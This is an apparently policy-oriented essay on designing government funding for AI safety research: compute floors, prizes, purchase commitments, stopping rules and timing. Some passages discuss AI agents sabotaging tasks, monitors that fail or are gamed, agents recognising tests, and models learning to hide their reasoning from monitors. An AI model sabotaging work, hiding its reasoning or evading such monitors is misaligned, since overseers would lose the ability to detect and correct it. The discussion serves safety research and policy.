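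A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect whatever the reason, but a close connection between a safety test and capability suggests that the improvement would have come without a subsidy. A subsidy is likely to add the most where safety stays the same or gets worse as capability improves. A compute floor or tax credit could give full weight to work on those problems and less to the rest. Companies would then have a reason to choose tests with a weak connection to capability, including some that measure nothing important, so the regulator would have to choose the tests itself.

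Nobody has measured the spillover from safety research as a whole into capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that a developer spending 25 percent of its compute on safety gains as much capability progress from that work as it would from spending another 5 percent on capability research. Gan's tests of spillover also use a ratio of one to five. The AI Futures Project's proposed minimums would leave only 5 percent of compute for capability research, so spillover of this size would double the effective compute for capability research.

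Gan compared 13 assumptions about how safety research works and found that uncertainty about spillover mattered most. A fixed split chosen in advance did almost as well as one chosen with full knowledge when there was no spillover, but with spillover it could leave the chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary under the main assumptions. Spillover reduces the burden of safety spending on customers by shortening their wait for better models, so a regulator who knew about it would have required more safety spending.

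A regulator could measure spillover directly by training several models with a new safety method and several without it, then comparing them on capability tests that the developer had not seen. With three 8-billion-parameter models in each group, this would cost about $118,000. The result might not hold for a frontier model, but the regulator could test dozens of methods this way for less than 1 percent of what a 5 percent floor would require Anthropic to spend in a year.

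## Prizes and purchase commitments for safety results

A prize moves the cost of failure from the government to the researchers. If a ministry offers £20 million for a reliable way to catch AI agents that sabotage their work, and every team fails, the ministry pays nothing and the teams lose what they spent. Officials also don't have to guess which team has the best idea. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, see this as an advantage when researchers know their chances of success better than the funder does, but they would pay for results in addition to grants, not instead of them.

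### When a team would enter

A team that cares only about money will enter if:

chance of winning × prize > cost

Suppose a project costs £2 million and has a 10 percent chance of success. The prize must be more than £20 million to make the project worth attempting, since a tenth of £20 million only covers the cost. On average the government would pay about £2 million, the same as for a grant.

But the team needs the £2 million long before it can win anything. If its backers expect to earn 15 percent a year on average and the work takes three years, the cost rises to £2 million × 1.15³, or £3.04 million. Rivals also raise the required prize. Suppose four equally good teams enter with different ideas, and only the first to succeed gets paid. The chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, so each has about an 8.2 percent chance of winning. If all five have the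 same idea, they will succeed or fail together, and each has only a 2 percent chance of winning.

| Situation | Chance of winning | Cost to the team | Prize must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team with its own money | 10% | £2m | £20m |
| One team with outside backers | 10% | £3.04m | £30m |
| Five teams with different ideas | 8.2% | £3.04m | £37m |
| Five teams with the same idea | 2% | £3.04m | £152m |

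With five different ideas, the government would pay £15 million on average, compared with £10 million for five grants. The extra £5 million goes to the teams' backers and may be worth paying if officials can't tell which five teams deserve a grant. Overconfident teams will also enter, but at their own expense.

Real researchers also want recognition, so some will enter for less. Others will refuse even a generous prize because one failure would bankrupt them.

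### Variants of payment by results

The simplest version is a prize for meeting a target the funder states in advance. A funder who cannot describe the target can wait and reward good work afterwards. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, did this for research on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Harms gave about two dozen researchers $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September, roughly $3,000 each on average. These prizes can affect what people work on only if researchers expect more of them. Harms hopes to make them large and regular, and acknowledges that the first awards were improvised and reflected one person's judgment.

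Milestone payments divide a project into stages. Suppose the first stage of the £2 million project costs £0.5 million and has a 40 percent chance of success, and the second costs £1.5 million and has a 25 percent chance. The project's overall chance of success is still 10 percent. Leaving aside the cost of borrowing, the government could pay slightly more than £1.25 million for the first result and £6 million for the second. A team that completed the first stage would then have most of the money it needed for the second. In return, the government would accept a 30 percent chance of paying £1.25 million for a project that later fails.

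In an advance market commitment, a government promises to pay a stated price for a product that does not yet exist, provided it meets a specification. The promise guards against what economists call the hold-up problem, in which a company spends years developing a product and its main customer then bargains the price down.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-known advance market commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007, Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, ran the scheme from 2009.

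Companies competed for ten-year contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose, plus a subsidy for the first doses. A company's share of the fund depended on how much it promised to supply. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, 15 percent of the projected need, and each secured 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. Kremer and colleagues explain that if the fund had simply subsidized every dose, a sole supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

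By 2020, three companies had developed vaccines and health services had immunised more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than it did for the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought without such a commitment. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, report these figures but acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it.

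The scheme's effect on research looks much weaker. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and versions for developing countries were already in late trials. Gavi's final evaluation found no evidence that the commitment had sped up research on the vaccines in development. It also found serious shortages in the first three or four years and little competition on price.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) was the scheme's main critic. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) calculates that Pfizer and GSK received $1.238 billion, or 82 percent of the fund, and argues that the price was higher than necessary. Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little was the bigger danger. They estimate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if the lower price had only a 4 percent chance of driving the companies away. But both companies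 later kept supplying the vaccine at $2.90, so Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one would probably have taken less from the start.

The vaccine scheme is good evidence that a purchase commitment can increase the supply of a nearly finished product. Most of AI safety needs discoveries, and the scheme provides little evidence about whether a purchase commitment can produce them.

### Prizes in AI safety

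Most prizes in AI safety have been small and private. The AI Alignment Prize ran from 2017 to 2019 and drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds, according to the online forum LessWrong. The organisers blamed a lack of prestige and the time it took to run. The first rounds may also have used up a small pool of interested people.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, offered prizes for algorithms that would make a model answer honestly when it knows the answer. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 proposals winning between $5,000 and $20,000 each and another 24 winning $1,000 each. That averages about $1,400 per proposal, enough for nine hours of work at the $150 an hour that Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid human researchers. ARC got many new ideas cheaply but was still working on the problem afterwards.

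ARC's latest contest has a much narrower target. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) ask for an algorithm that reads a neural network's weights and estimates its average output over random inputs. The organisers can score every entry because they can compute the true average precisely by running the network many times. Later rounds will offer at least $100,000. The first networks have fewer than 600,000 weights, so almost anyone can afford to take part. However, the weights are random, so a winning method may not work on a trained model.

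*公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the nonprofit SFC offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million to non-government bodies for getting frontier AI labs to help inspect one another's safety before deployment. An independent auditor would lead each inspection, using staff and computing power from a rival lab. The prize's success depends more on whether the labs agree to take part than on a scientific breakthrough.

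Governments have more experience with prizes in other fields. American federal agencies ran 814 competitions between 2010 and 2020 and awarded about $243 million, or about $300,000 each, according to CSET's *How Prize Competitions Enable AI Innovation*. CSET presents this as a bargain, but the figure excludes what the losing teams spent. CSET also says that prizes suit specific, measurable problems and cannot replace other research funding.

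### Public schemes in 2025 and 2026

Japan's government technology funding agency, NEDO, has run a public prize with a category for AI safety. The *GENIAC-PRIZE* offered ¥800 million across four themes, including a first prize for safety of ¥70 million, a little under half a million dollars. Safety entrants had to identify a risk from generative AI and develop a way to reduce it. According to NEDO, judges assessed whether their evaluation method was sound and how widely the work could help, whereas entries on patent searches competed on measured performance. Safety entrants could therefore choose a test that suited their own method, so the judges had to check for this.

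The organisers chose 42 winners from more than 200 applications across all themes, according to a winner's press release carried by Washinmura (2026). NEDO's flyer for the next contest, *GENIAC-PRIZE* (2026), lists staff shortages in essential services and AI for robots and other machines as the themes. A team that had spent the year preparing a second safety entry would have had no theme to submit it under. Safety researchers in Britain had the same problem when UK AISI dropped the second round of the Alignment Project, but it is worse with a prize because the team has been spending its own money.

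Britain has made an advance market commitment for AI chips. In December 2026, it awarded contracts worth £146.8 million to Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to the UK government's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026). That is more than five times the funding for the Alignment Project's first round. The chips must outperform existing hardware, but the government is paying for speed rather than a safety result. The chips will become part of the AI Research Resource, where safety researchers may use them. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) allocates a separate £18 million to research on hardware security.

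Another British scheme pays companies to test prototypes with government departments. One of its first four competitions was for tools that test the security of AI agents, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. Companies can receive some money upfront and keep the intellectual property. Wraight (2026) reports in *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* that the scheme has since grown to £180 million and awarded its first two contracts, to Doubleword and Arondite.

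A US Senate bill would have the National Science Foundation offer AI prizes in areas from cybersecurity to farming, according to Congress Docket's *Prize competitions for artificial intelligence research and development*.

### Which results officials can check

A formal proof is the easiest safety result to reward because a computer can check it, as in the Safeguarded AI programme. The funder still has to choose a theorem worth proving, because a valid proof about a power grid would win the prize even if the model of the grid were incomplete.

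Officials can score a detection method on hidden tests. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, held in autumn 2026, worked this way. Teams submitted code that predicted whether an AI system had answered a question correctly, and the organisers ran it on unreleased responses. The ten best teams had to publish their code to appear in the final ranking. A safety prize should have a similar condition, so that every developer can use the winning method.

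Officials can test secure hardware by hiring several teams of attackers and giving them a few months to steal a model's weights from it. If the teams fail, the hardware might still have a flaw that a hostile state would find, but the result is good enough to justify a purchase.

Nobody can test whether a future AI system is aligned, because it does not exist yet. Even with a finished agent, testers would have to spend about $12 million, at $4 a session, to be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than once in a million sessions. That result would cover only the kinds of situation they had tried, and the agent might have recognised the test. Delaying the prize decision would help only if the failure came to light before the government paid.

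### How teams could game a target

Suppose a government offers £20 million for a monitor that catches at least 95 percent of sabotage by AI agents in a hidden test. A monitor that flags every session would win, so officials could also require that the winner flag at most 1 percent of harmless sessions. But if agents sabotage only one session in 100,000, people could still have to read about 1,000 harmless sessions for each sabotaged one.

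A team could also win by luck. If the hidden test has 200 cases of sabotage, a monitor that really catches 93 percent has a one-in-six chance of passing. With ten attempts on fresh cases, its chance of passing at least once rises to 84 percent. Officials could prevent this by allowing one final attempt on 2,000 cases, which the same monitor would almost never pass.

A bigger test does not help if the cases are too alike. If the organisers made them all by prompting one model to misbehave, a team could build a monitor that detects patterns specific to that model and misses sabotage by any other. The organisers would do better to freeze the submissions and then pay attackers to get past them.

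Kremer and colleagues warn that companies may lobby before the contest starts for specifications that fit their own product and exclude their rivals'. An AI company might, for instance, ask for a monitor that reads internal activity in a format only its own models produce. Like the vaccine makers, it might also collect the money for something it had nearly finished.

Some contests reward ideas as well as scores. In 2025, ARC Prize (unrelated to the Alignment Research Center) ran an AI reasoning contest with private tests and reported the cost per task. The team with the highest score received $25,000, the best paper won $50,000, and nobody claimed the grand prize. A paper award gives teams less reason to chase small gains in test scores, but the funder has to rely on judges again.

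### The compute bill

Small teams often can't afford the experiments that would win a prize. The chip bill for comparing two training methods on 8-billion-parameter models is $118,000. A team with a 10 percent chance of winning would need a prize of more than $1.18 million to cover that bill on average, which is over four times everything ARC paid out in 2022. At the same odds, the prize for a single $74 million training run of a 400-billion-parameter model would have to be more than $740 million. Large prizes for this kind of work would therefore mainly attract the big AI companies, while small prizes favour theory and cheap experiments.

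A government could address this by choosing finalists using written plans and small experiments, then giving them computing time. Suppose chips account for £1.5 million of the £2 million project. If the government supplies them to five finalists with different ideas, each team has to find only £0.5 million, and the prize it needs falls from £37 million to about £9 million. The chips would cost the government £7.5 million, even if every team failed. Its average total bill would still fall from £15 million to about £11 million, because the teams would need to borrow less.

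The five finalists would need about 3.4 million chip-hours, or 7 percent of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Japan's 2026 student contest already offers both computing resources, worth up to ¥400 million, and ¥30 million in prizes, according to METI, the economy ministry. Finalists who want to study a closed model would still need its developer's permission.

### Matching the instrument to maturity

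Kraprayoon's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) would match the type of funding to the maturity of the technology. Fundamental research would get small, fast grants, partly because more than 10 percent of projects in an earlier National Science Foundation programme led to transformative results. DARPA and its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, IARPA, would run riskier programmes with national security uses. Where researchers can define clear technical milestones, the government would make advance market commitments and set up focused research organisations, which are teams built to solve one problem. Kraprayoon's example of work with such milestones is a secure environment for training large AI models across a whole cluster of chips.

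The rule is a sensible starting point, but maturity does not determine whether anyone can check the result. A proof may be many years away and still be easy to verify. Companies have trained models on human feedback for years, yet nobody can specify a test that would show the method will keep working on much stronger systems.

| Safety result | How officials could check it | Suitable payment |
|---|---|---|
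| A new theory of how models acquire goals | Expert judgment, perhaps years later | Grant, with a possible prize afterwards |
| A proof of a stated theorem | By computer | Prize for a stated target |
| A monitor that detects sabotage | Hidden tests and paid attackers | Milestone payments or computing time, then a prize |
| Secure servers for testing models | Attacks and speed measurements | Advance market commitment |
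| Assurance that a future system is aligned | No adequate test | Grant |

Secure servers would be a good first purchase commitment for safety, since today's secure enclaves are too slow for outside evaluators to use routinely on large models. A government could commit £100 million towards 2,000 servers that run a 400-billion-parameter model at 70 percent of normal speed and withstand three months of attacks. A supplier that promised 500 of them would reserve a quarter of the fund, paid as £50,000 for each server delivered. AI developers would pay the rest. If they refused to buy servers that had passed every test, the government would learn that its specification had left out something they needed, and it would still have most of its money.

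## Funding research whose success cannot be dated

A purchase commitment suits secure servers because engineers know roughly how to build them. In much of alignment research, nobody knows whether an approach will work, let alone when, so funders have to keep deciding whether to continue supporting it.

### How well researchers predict research

In April 2024, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to understand sparse autoencoders better and to apply them to larger models. These tools break a model's internal activity into patterns. By March 2025, the team had decided to make this work a lower priority.

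Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked on that team, had tested whether the method helped detect users with harmful intentions, including those who hid a request behind an unfamiliar jailbreak. They compared it with a linear probe, a much simpler detector that adds up a model's internal activity using learned weights. The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector that used about 20 of the autoencoder's patterns worked on familiar prompts but did clearly worse on new ones. Extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

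The researchers had expected the autoencoder to have an advantage on new jailbreaks, and the probe's success also surprised them. They now think that probes, which need little compute, could help monitor frontier models. One test isn't enough to reject autoencoders, and this may have been a poor task for them, but several other groups had also reported disappointing results. Smith and colleagues find it extremely hard to tell whether a flaw is fundamental or could be fixed with more work, which is what a funder most needs to know. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the team later dropped its goal of fully reverse-engineering models.

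Experts also struggle with narrower predictions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts which of two ideas from published papers had scored better on a set of benchmarks. The pairs covered five topics, including alignment. The majority vote of five experts was right for 48.9 percent of the 45 pairs, slightly below chance. With so few pairs, their true accuracy could plausibly be between a third and nearly two-thirds.

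Wen and colleagues trained a language model on past results, and it got 64.4 percent of the same pairs right. It did about as well on unpublished ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains models with only 8 billion parameters for a similar task, so a funder could afford to run one on every proposal. But predicting which of two finished methods will score higher is probably easier than predicting whether a new theory will lead to useful results in five years.

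Forecasts of AI progress have often been too low. In a 2022 tournament, participants underestimated progress on several benchmarks, and those with the best forecasting records underestimated it most, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Safety may be different, because in another tournament, on the forecasting platform Hypermind, the only benchmark on which progress fell short of predictions measured robustness. Forecasters can overestimate capabilities too, as they did on one benchmark in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

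### When to stop paying

Someone who can't predict the date of a breakthrough may still be able to estimate its breakthrough rate, λ. This is the chance per year that a research line succeeds, given that it has not yet succeeded. If the rate is constant:

chance of success by year T = 1 − e^(−λT)

With λ = 0.2, the average wait is five years. The chance of success is 45 percent within three years and 86 percent within ten. If the funder is certain that the approach can work, three years of failure are no reason to stop, because the average remaining wait is still five years.

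Usually, though, the approach may be hopeless. Let p₀ be the funder's initial belief that it can work, expressed as a probability. A hopeless line always fails, while a viable one fails only for a while, so each year without success makes the hopeless explanation more likely. After t years, the belief is:

p(t) = p₀e^(−λt) / (p₀e^(−λt) + 1 − p₀)

The numerator is the probability that the line of research is viable but has not succeeded yet. The denominator adds the probability that it is hopeless. If p₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the numerator is 0.27 after three years and the denominator is 0.77, so the probability that the line is viable has fallen to 0.35.

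Suppose a success would be worth V to society and the research costs c a year. Another year of work is worth about pλV, so the funder should stop when that falls below c. With V = £200 million and c = £10 million, this happens when p falls to 0.25, after about 5.5 years. Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, derive the same rule. The belief p can only fall in this model, so the funder has no reason to pay for another year in the hope that the outlook will improve.

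| Stop after | Belief by then | Chance of success | Average spending | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 35% | 23% | £26m | £19m |
| 5.5 years | 25% | 33% | £44m | £23m |
| 10 years | 12% | 43% | £72m | £15m |
| 15 years | 5% | 48% | £99m | −£4m |

These averages account for the money saved when a project succeeds early, but they value a pound in ten years the same as a pound today. Even with the best stopping date, the project fails two times out of three, so a minister who looked only at the outcome would usually conclude that funding it had been a mistake.

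The exact stopping date matters much less than the initial belief. Stopping after four years or seven would reduce average net benefit by only about £1 million. But someone who began 80 percent confident would continue for more than 12 years, while someone who began 30 percent confident would stop after 15 months. Experts predict results so badly that well-informed people could easily disagree by that much.

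Failure is also weaker evidence against slow research. If a viable line of research took an average of 20 years to succeed instead of five, three years without success would lower the estimated probability that it is viable only from 50 to 46 percent. A ministry that ended an alignment theory programme at that point would have learned almost nothing about whether the approach works. But success would have to be worth at least £400 million to justify starting such a slow project at £10 million a year.

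Real projects also produce partial results, which can raise or lower confidence that the project will succeed. Officials usually hear about those results from the researchers they are paying.

### Progress the funder cannot see

Bergemann and Hege study a researcher who can spend the funder's money on something other than the funded project. (Dirk Bergemann's team later won one of the Alignment Project grants.) An academic team could divert money without stealing it, for example by using an alignment grant to write papers that are better for its members' careers.

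Suppose the team in the example would value £10 million of other work at the full £10 million. In the last year of funding, it will work on the project only if the expected reward for success is at least £10 million. The funder must also expect at least £10 million of benefit after paying that reward. The expected value of the year's work therefore has to be at least £20 million, and funding stops at a belief of 50 percent instead of 25. The belief in the example starts at 50 percent, so the project would never begin, even though honest work on it would be worth £23 million on average.

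This is an extreme case, because most alignment researchers care about the result. If the team valued each diverted pound at only 20p, the same reasoning would put the stopping point at 30 percent. The funder would then stop after 4.2 years, still more than a year too early.

Success also ends the grant, which gives researchers a reason to take their time. If they waste a year and the funder knows it but can't prove it, nobody has learned anything about the project, so it looks as promising as before and is still worth funding. The researchers know this and can waste another year. A funder who doesn't know about the waste counts the year as a failed attempt, becomes more pessimistic and eventually stops funding the project.

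Bergemann and Hege find that a project is worth more when the funder can't see what the researchers do, because the researchers then can't count on endless renewals. This is an argument for an end date that officials can't easily extend, though they can still read reports. They can also attach conditions that are simple to check, as Coefficient Giving did when it made $52 million of Resolution's grant depend on hiring and the need for compute.

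Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study projects that need two breakthroughs, of which the funder can verify only the second. They cite a survey in which 86 percent of software practitioners had come across false reports, most often about estimates and project status.

Suppose a team must first find a pattern in an AI model's internal activity that accompanies sabotage, and then build a monitor that passes a hidden test. If the only deadline is at three years, a team that has found nothing by month 30 may see little chance of finishing and stop trying while still drawing salaries. If officials instead threaten to cancel the project unless the team reports a pattern by month 30, the team has a strong incentive to report one whether or not it is real.

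Green and Taylor's solution is a soft deadline. The funder might guarantee money for 24 months and then ask whether the team has found the pattern. A team that says yes gets a final 12 months. A team that says no goes on probation, during which the funder may cancel the project at random. If the team reports progress during probation, it also gets a final 12 months.

A team has little to gain from a false report, because 12 months is probably too short to complete both stages. A team that has found the pattern has reason to say so, since staying on probation risks cancellation. If the chance of cancellation were 5 percent a month, a team would have a 54 percent chance of surviving a year of probation. Green and Taylor also find that the funder gains from making progress reports slightly burdensome to submit, so a little paperwork can be useful.

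A minister would find random cancellation hard to defend, because two teams with identical records could be treated differently. Britain already allocates public computing time by lottery, but applicants who lose haven't spent two years on a project. Random cancellation might be more acceptable if the agency secretly drew the end date at the start. In a related model by Feng, Westerfield and colleagues, a sponsor that can't commit to a lottery gives the contractor more time.

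Officials can also rely less on what researchers tell them. In a later account of its change of direction, Google DeepMind's interpretability team warns that it is easy to do research that makes no real progress. It recommends limiting the time for open-ended exploration, testing methods on a measurable task, and trying the simplest method first. A grant agreement could require researchers to compare their method with a simple one, as in the test that revealed the weakness of sparse autoencoders. A university team whose next grant depended on sparse autoencoders would have had less reason to run that test than Google's researchers, who could publish the result and move to other work.

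### Spreading money over several lines

A funder can improve the odds by backing several approaches. If each has a one-in-three chance of succeeding within 5.5 years, independently of the others, backing three gives a 70 percent chance that at least one will succeed.

Funding several approaches helps much less if they all depend on the same assumption. For example, a funder might pay for several ways to monitor an AI agent by reading its written reasoning. All of them would fail if capable models learned to hide what they were doing. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that models do not learn this, and that each approach then has a two-in-three chance of success. Each approach has a one-in-three chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds cannot exceed 50 percent, however many are funded.

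| Number of lines | Chance of at least one success if unrelated | If all share one assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 70% | 48% |
| 5 | 87% | 50% |
| 10 | 98% | 50% |

Going from three lines of research to five adds 17 percentage points to the chance of success if the lines are unrelated, but less than two if they all depend on the same assumption. The number of grants is therefore a poor measure of how well a programme has spread its risk, as with ARIA's Safeguarded AI, whose projects depend on one another.

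Lines of research that share an assumption should also stop sooner. One year of failure by five teams is as discouraging as five years of failure by one, so belief in the assumption falls to 25 percent in about 13 months. By then the five teams will have had a one-in-three chance of success, the same as one team would have in 5.5 years for the same cost. Adding teams therefore makes the research faster without improving its odds. Speed is valuable if dangerous AI might arrive first, but five teams working for a year may achieve less than one working for five years, because later experiments build on earlier ones.

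An agency could find shared assumptions by asking every applicant which discovery would make them abandon the project. If 20 of 60 applicants gave the same answer, reviewers could treat their proposals as competing for one part of the budget. Applicants might give convenient answers, but reviewers in the field could probably spot many of them.

Spreading risk also helps politically. With five unrelated lines, a minister could announce at the start that three or four would probably fail, and still have an 87 percent chance of at least one success. That is much easier to defend than a single project with a one-in-three chance. If the lines shared an assumption, however, there would be an even chance that all five would fail and the minister would have to explain why.

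### Long grants that tolerate failure

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised dropping the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammals, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi put nearly all the money into that project anyway. When the grant came up for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi shared a 2007 Nobel Prize for the work.

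Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell this story before testing whether more tolerant funding leads to more breakthroughs. They studied biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private research organisation. It appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once and lets them change projects freely. If it doesn't renew a scientist, it keeps funding them for two years while they look for other money. A typical NIH grant in the study lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project.

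The researchers compared 69 Hughes scientists with 348 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. After adjusting for earlier differences, they found that a Hughes appointment increased the number of papers by 39 percent and the number in the most-cited 1 percent by about 97 percent. Hughes scientists also had more failures, publishing 35 percent more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before, which suggests they were taking bigger risks.

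The institute may have been good at choosing people who were about to do their best work. Universities nominate the candidates, so a larger number of adventurous applicants is unlikely to explain the difference. Hughes scientists also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH funding. The study is therefore stronger evidence that tolerant funding changes what people work on than that it is good value. NIH (2021) compared two of its own high-risk awards, one for individual scientists and one for projects, and found no significant difference in how transformative the work appeared, though its samples were small.

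The timing of the gains is the most awkward result for a government, because Hughes scientists did not pull ahead until four or five years after their appointment. The institute's first review was lenient, and a scientist's recent achievements clearly affected the outcome only at the second, about ten years in. A ministry that judged the same programme after three years would have seen no benefit and might have closed it. AI Forge revises its list of challenges every six months, a tenth of the average wait in the example.

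A legislature that votes money every year can't easily promise support for a decade. It could instead pay for a whole five-year grant in the first year, perhaps through an independent trust, so that legislators could not cancel it in the next budget. The government could not stop early, but in the example it would not want to stop before 5.5 years. Ministers would still face several years of questions about projects with little to show, and some would leave office before the results arrived. They would find it easier to defend a programme that had published its review dates and expected failure rate at the start.

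### Managers who can stop projects

DARPA gives its programme managers wide discretion to choose projects, change them and end them early. In principle, a manager could reassess a project as results came in and stop it at the right time. There is little direct evidence that this discretion leads to better research, because studies of the agency's famous successes do not show what would have happened under ordinary grants.

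Fixed terms for managers may help partly because other institutions find it hard to stop projects. Bergemann and Hege cite earlier work that found this problem throughout bureaucratic systems of research funding. An official who approved a project may extend it again rather than admit failure. A manager on a fixed term will eventually hand over to someone with less reputation at stake in the project. But a four-year term would end well before the 5.5 years in the example, and the new manager might cancel a good project to make room for one they favour.

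Kraprayoon proposes that NSF recruit researchers for fixed terms to manage small, fast grants in AI security. Those who did well could become full programme managers there or at DARPA. The scheme and support for doctoral students and recent graduates would together cost about $40 million a year, or $5–10 million as a pilot. The scheme would create a record of each manager's decisions before they controlled a large budget.

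This approach fits yearly budgets if the legislature votes money for a whole programme and lets the manager move it between projects. If the agency has to return unspent money at the end of the year, the manager has a reason to keep funding a weak project. A minister can leave individual cancellations to the manager, but someone still has to explain them to Parliament or Congress. A cancellation is easier to explain if the contract stated which result would lead the agency to stop.

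### Small, fast grants

From 1990 to 2006, NSF ran the Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER) programme. Researchers usually discussed an idea with a programme manager and then sent a proposal of a few pages, which the manager could approve without outside reviewers. NSF made 4,972 awards, averaging about $54,000. In 2005 it approved 76 percent of SGER proposals, more than three times the rate for ordinary NSF proposals, partly because managers had already discouraged unsuitable applicants.

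Kraprayoon cites a success rate of more than 10 percent from *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013). One grant supported early work on reading DNA by passing it through a tiny hole, which led to a new kind of sequencing. About two-thirds of the recipients who answered a survey had used their results in an ordinary grant proposal or planned to. Of those who had applied, 73 percent had won funding and some were still waiting for a decision.

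Wagner and Alexander are more cautious about the figure than Kraprayoon. They had no comparison group and relied on surveys, interviews and citations, so they can't tell how many of these discoveries would have happened anyway. They also think the success rate may be too high for a programme meant to take risks, and suspect that managers chose projects likely to work.

Fast grants would suit theorists and people whose ideas are cheap to test on an existing model. They would be less useful for expensive experiments, since a $54,000 grant would cover less than half the cost of comparing two training methods on 8-billion-parameter models. Recipients also told Wagner and Alexander that the grants were too short to train students, which is a drawback in a field with so few researchers.

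Of the three designs, this is the easiest to combine with yearly budgets, because an agency can pay the full amount at once. A failed $54,000 project is also unlikely to embarrass a minister. Awards without outside review could still look like favouritism, especially in a small field where managers know many of the applicants. Publishing every award and asking outsiders to check a sample afterwards would reduce that risk without slowing decisions.

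NSF's managers could spend up to 5 percent of the agency's budget on these grants, but a 2001 review found that they had spent about 0.6 percent. Wagner and Alexander suggest that the agency may not have rewarded managers for taking risks. A proposal in the Good Science Project's newsletter would have some managers make only small, fast grants. Those managers could not avoid risk by funding ordinary projects instead, though they could still pick the safest small ones.

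## Whether to spend now or later

The stopping rule for uncertain research doesn't include a deadline, but AI safety research has one, because a way to make dangerous AI safe is of little use once that AI is running. A government therefore has to decide how much money to spend this year and how much to save until AI systems can do more of the research.

### The race formula

Suppose a breakthrough comes at rate λ and dangerous AI comes at rate δ, with both rates constant and independent of each other. At any moment, the odds that the next of these events will be the breakthrough are λ to δ, so:

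chance that the breakthrough comes first = λ / (λ + δ)

If λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, dangerous AI takes five years to arrive on average, and the research has a one-in-three chance of succeeding first. Doubling λ or halving δ raises that chance to one half, so in this formula halving the speed of AI development helps as much as doubling the speed of safety research. If δ stays at 0.2, doubling λ again, to 0.4, raises the chance only to two-thirds.

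With the same numbers, a funder who waits two years takes a 33 percent risk that dangerous AI arrives in the meantime. Research that started then would need twice the breakthrough rate to have the same one-in-three chance of succeeding in time as research that starts now.

| Years of waiting | Chance that dangerous AI has not arrived | Breakthrough rate needed to match starting now |
|---|---|---|
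| 0 | 100% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 55% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 45% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 37% | 1.93 |

If a funder waits more than about five and a half years, no breakthrough rate is high enough to make up for the delay, because by then the chance that dangerous AI has still not arrived has fallen to one in three. Waiting does save money, though. At the same yearly cost, a funder who waits two years pays for an average of 1.7 years of research, compared with 3.3 years for one who starts now.

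The formula leaves out several factors that lower the chance of success. If there is only a 50 percent chance that the approach can work, the chance of a breakthrough in time falls from one in three to one in six. Safety may also need two breakthroughs, one after the other. The chance of getting both in time is one in nine, and doubling λ raises it to one in four. Developers then need time to adopt the result, and a one-year delay cuts any of these chances by almost a fifth.

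The most doubtful assumption is that the two rates are independent. More capable AI could speed up safety research, but it would also bring dangerous AI closer. If both rates double, the chance of success stays at one in three, but the outcome comes sooner. Capability spillover from safety research can also raise δ. A programme that doubled λ but raised δ from 0.2 to 0.25 would have a 44 percent chance of success, compared with 50 percent if δ had not changed.

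### When dangerous AI might arrive

Nobody knows δ, and forecasters disagree widely. In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should plan for a wide range of dates. His median for AI that could take over the world if misaligned is 2038, with an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years away. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting powerful AI early, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental work, but even his 80 percent range runs from 2027 to beyond 2050.

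A constant rate of about 0.06 a year would fit Ord's median, and 0.17 would fit Kokotajlo's. With λ = 0.1, the research finishes first 63 percent of the time at Ord's rate and 37 percent at Kokotajlo's. Speeding up the research by 10 percent adds about 2 percentage points in both cases. A minister can therefore decide that faster research is worth paying for without deciding which forecast is right.

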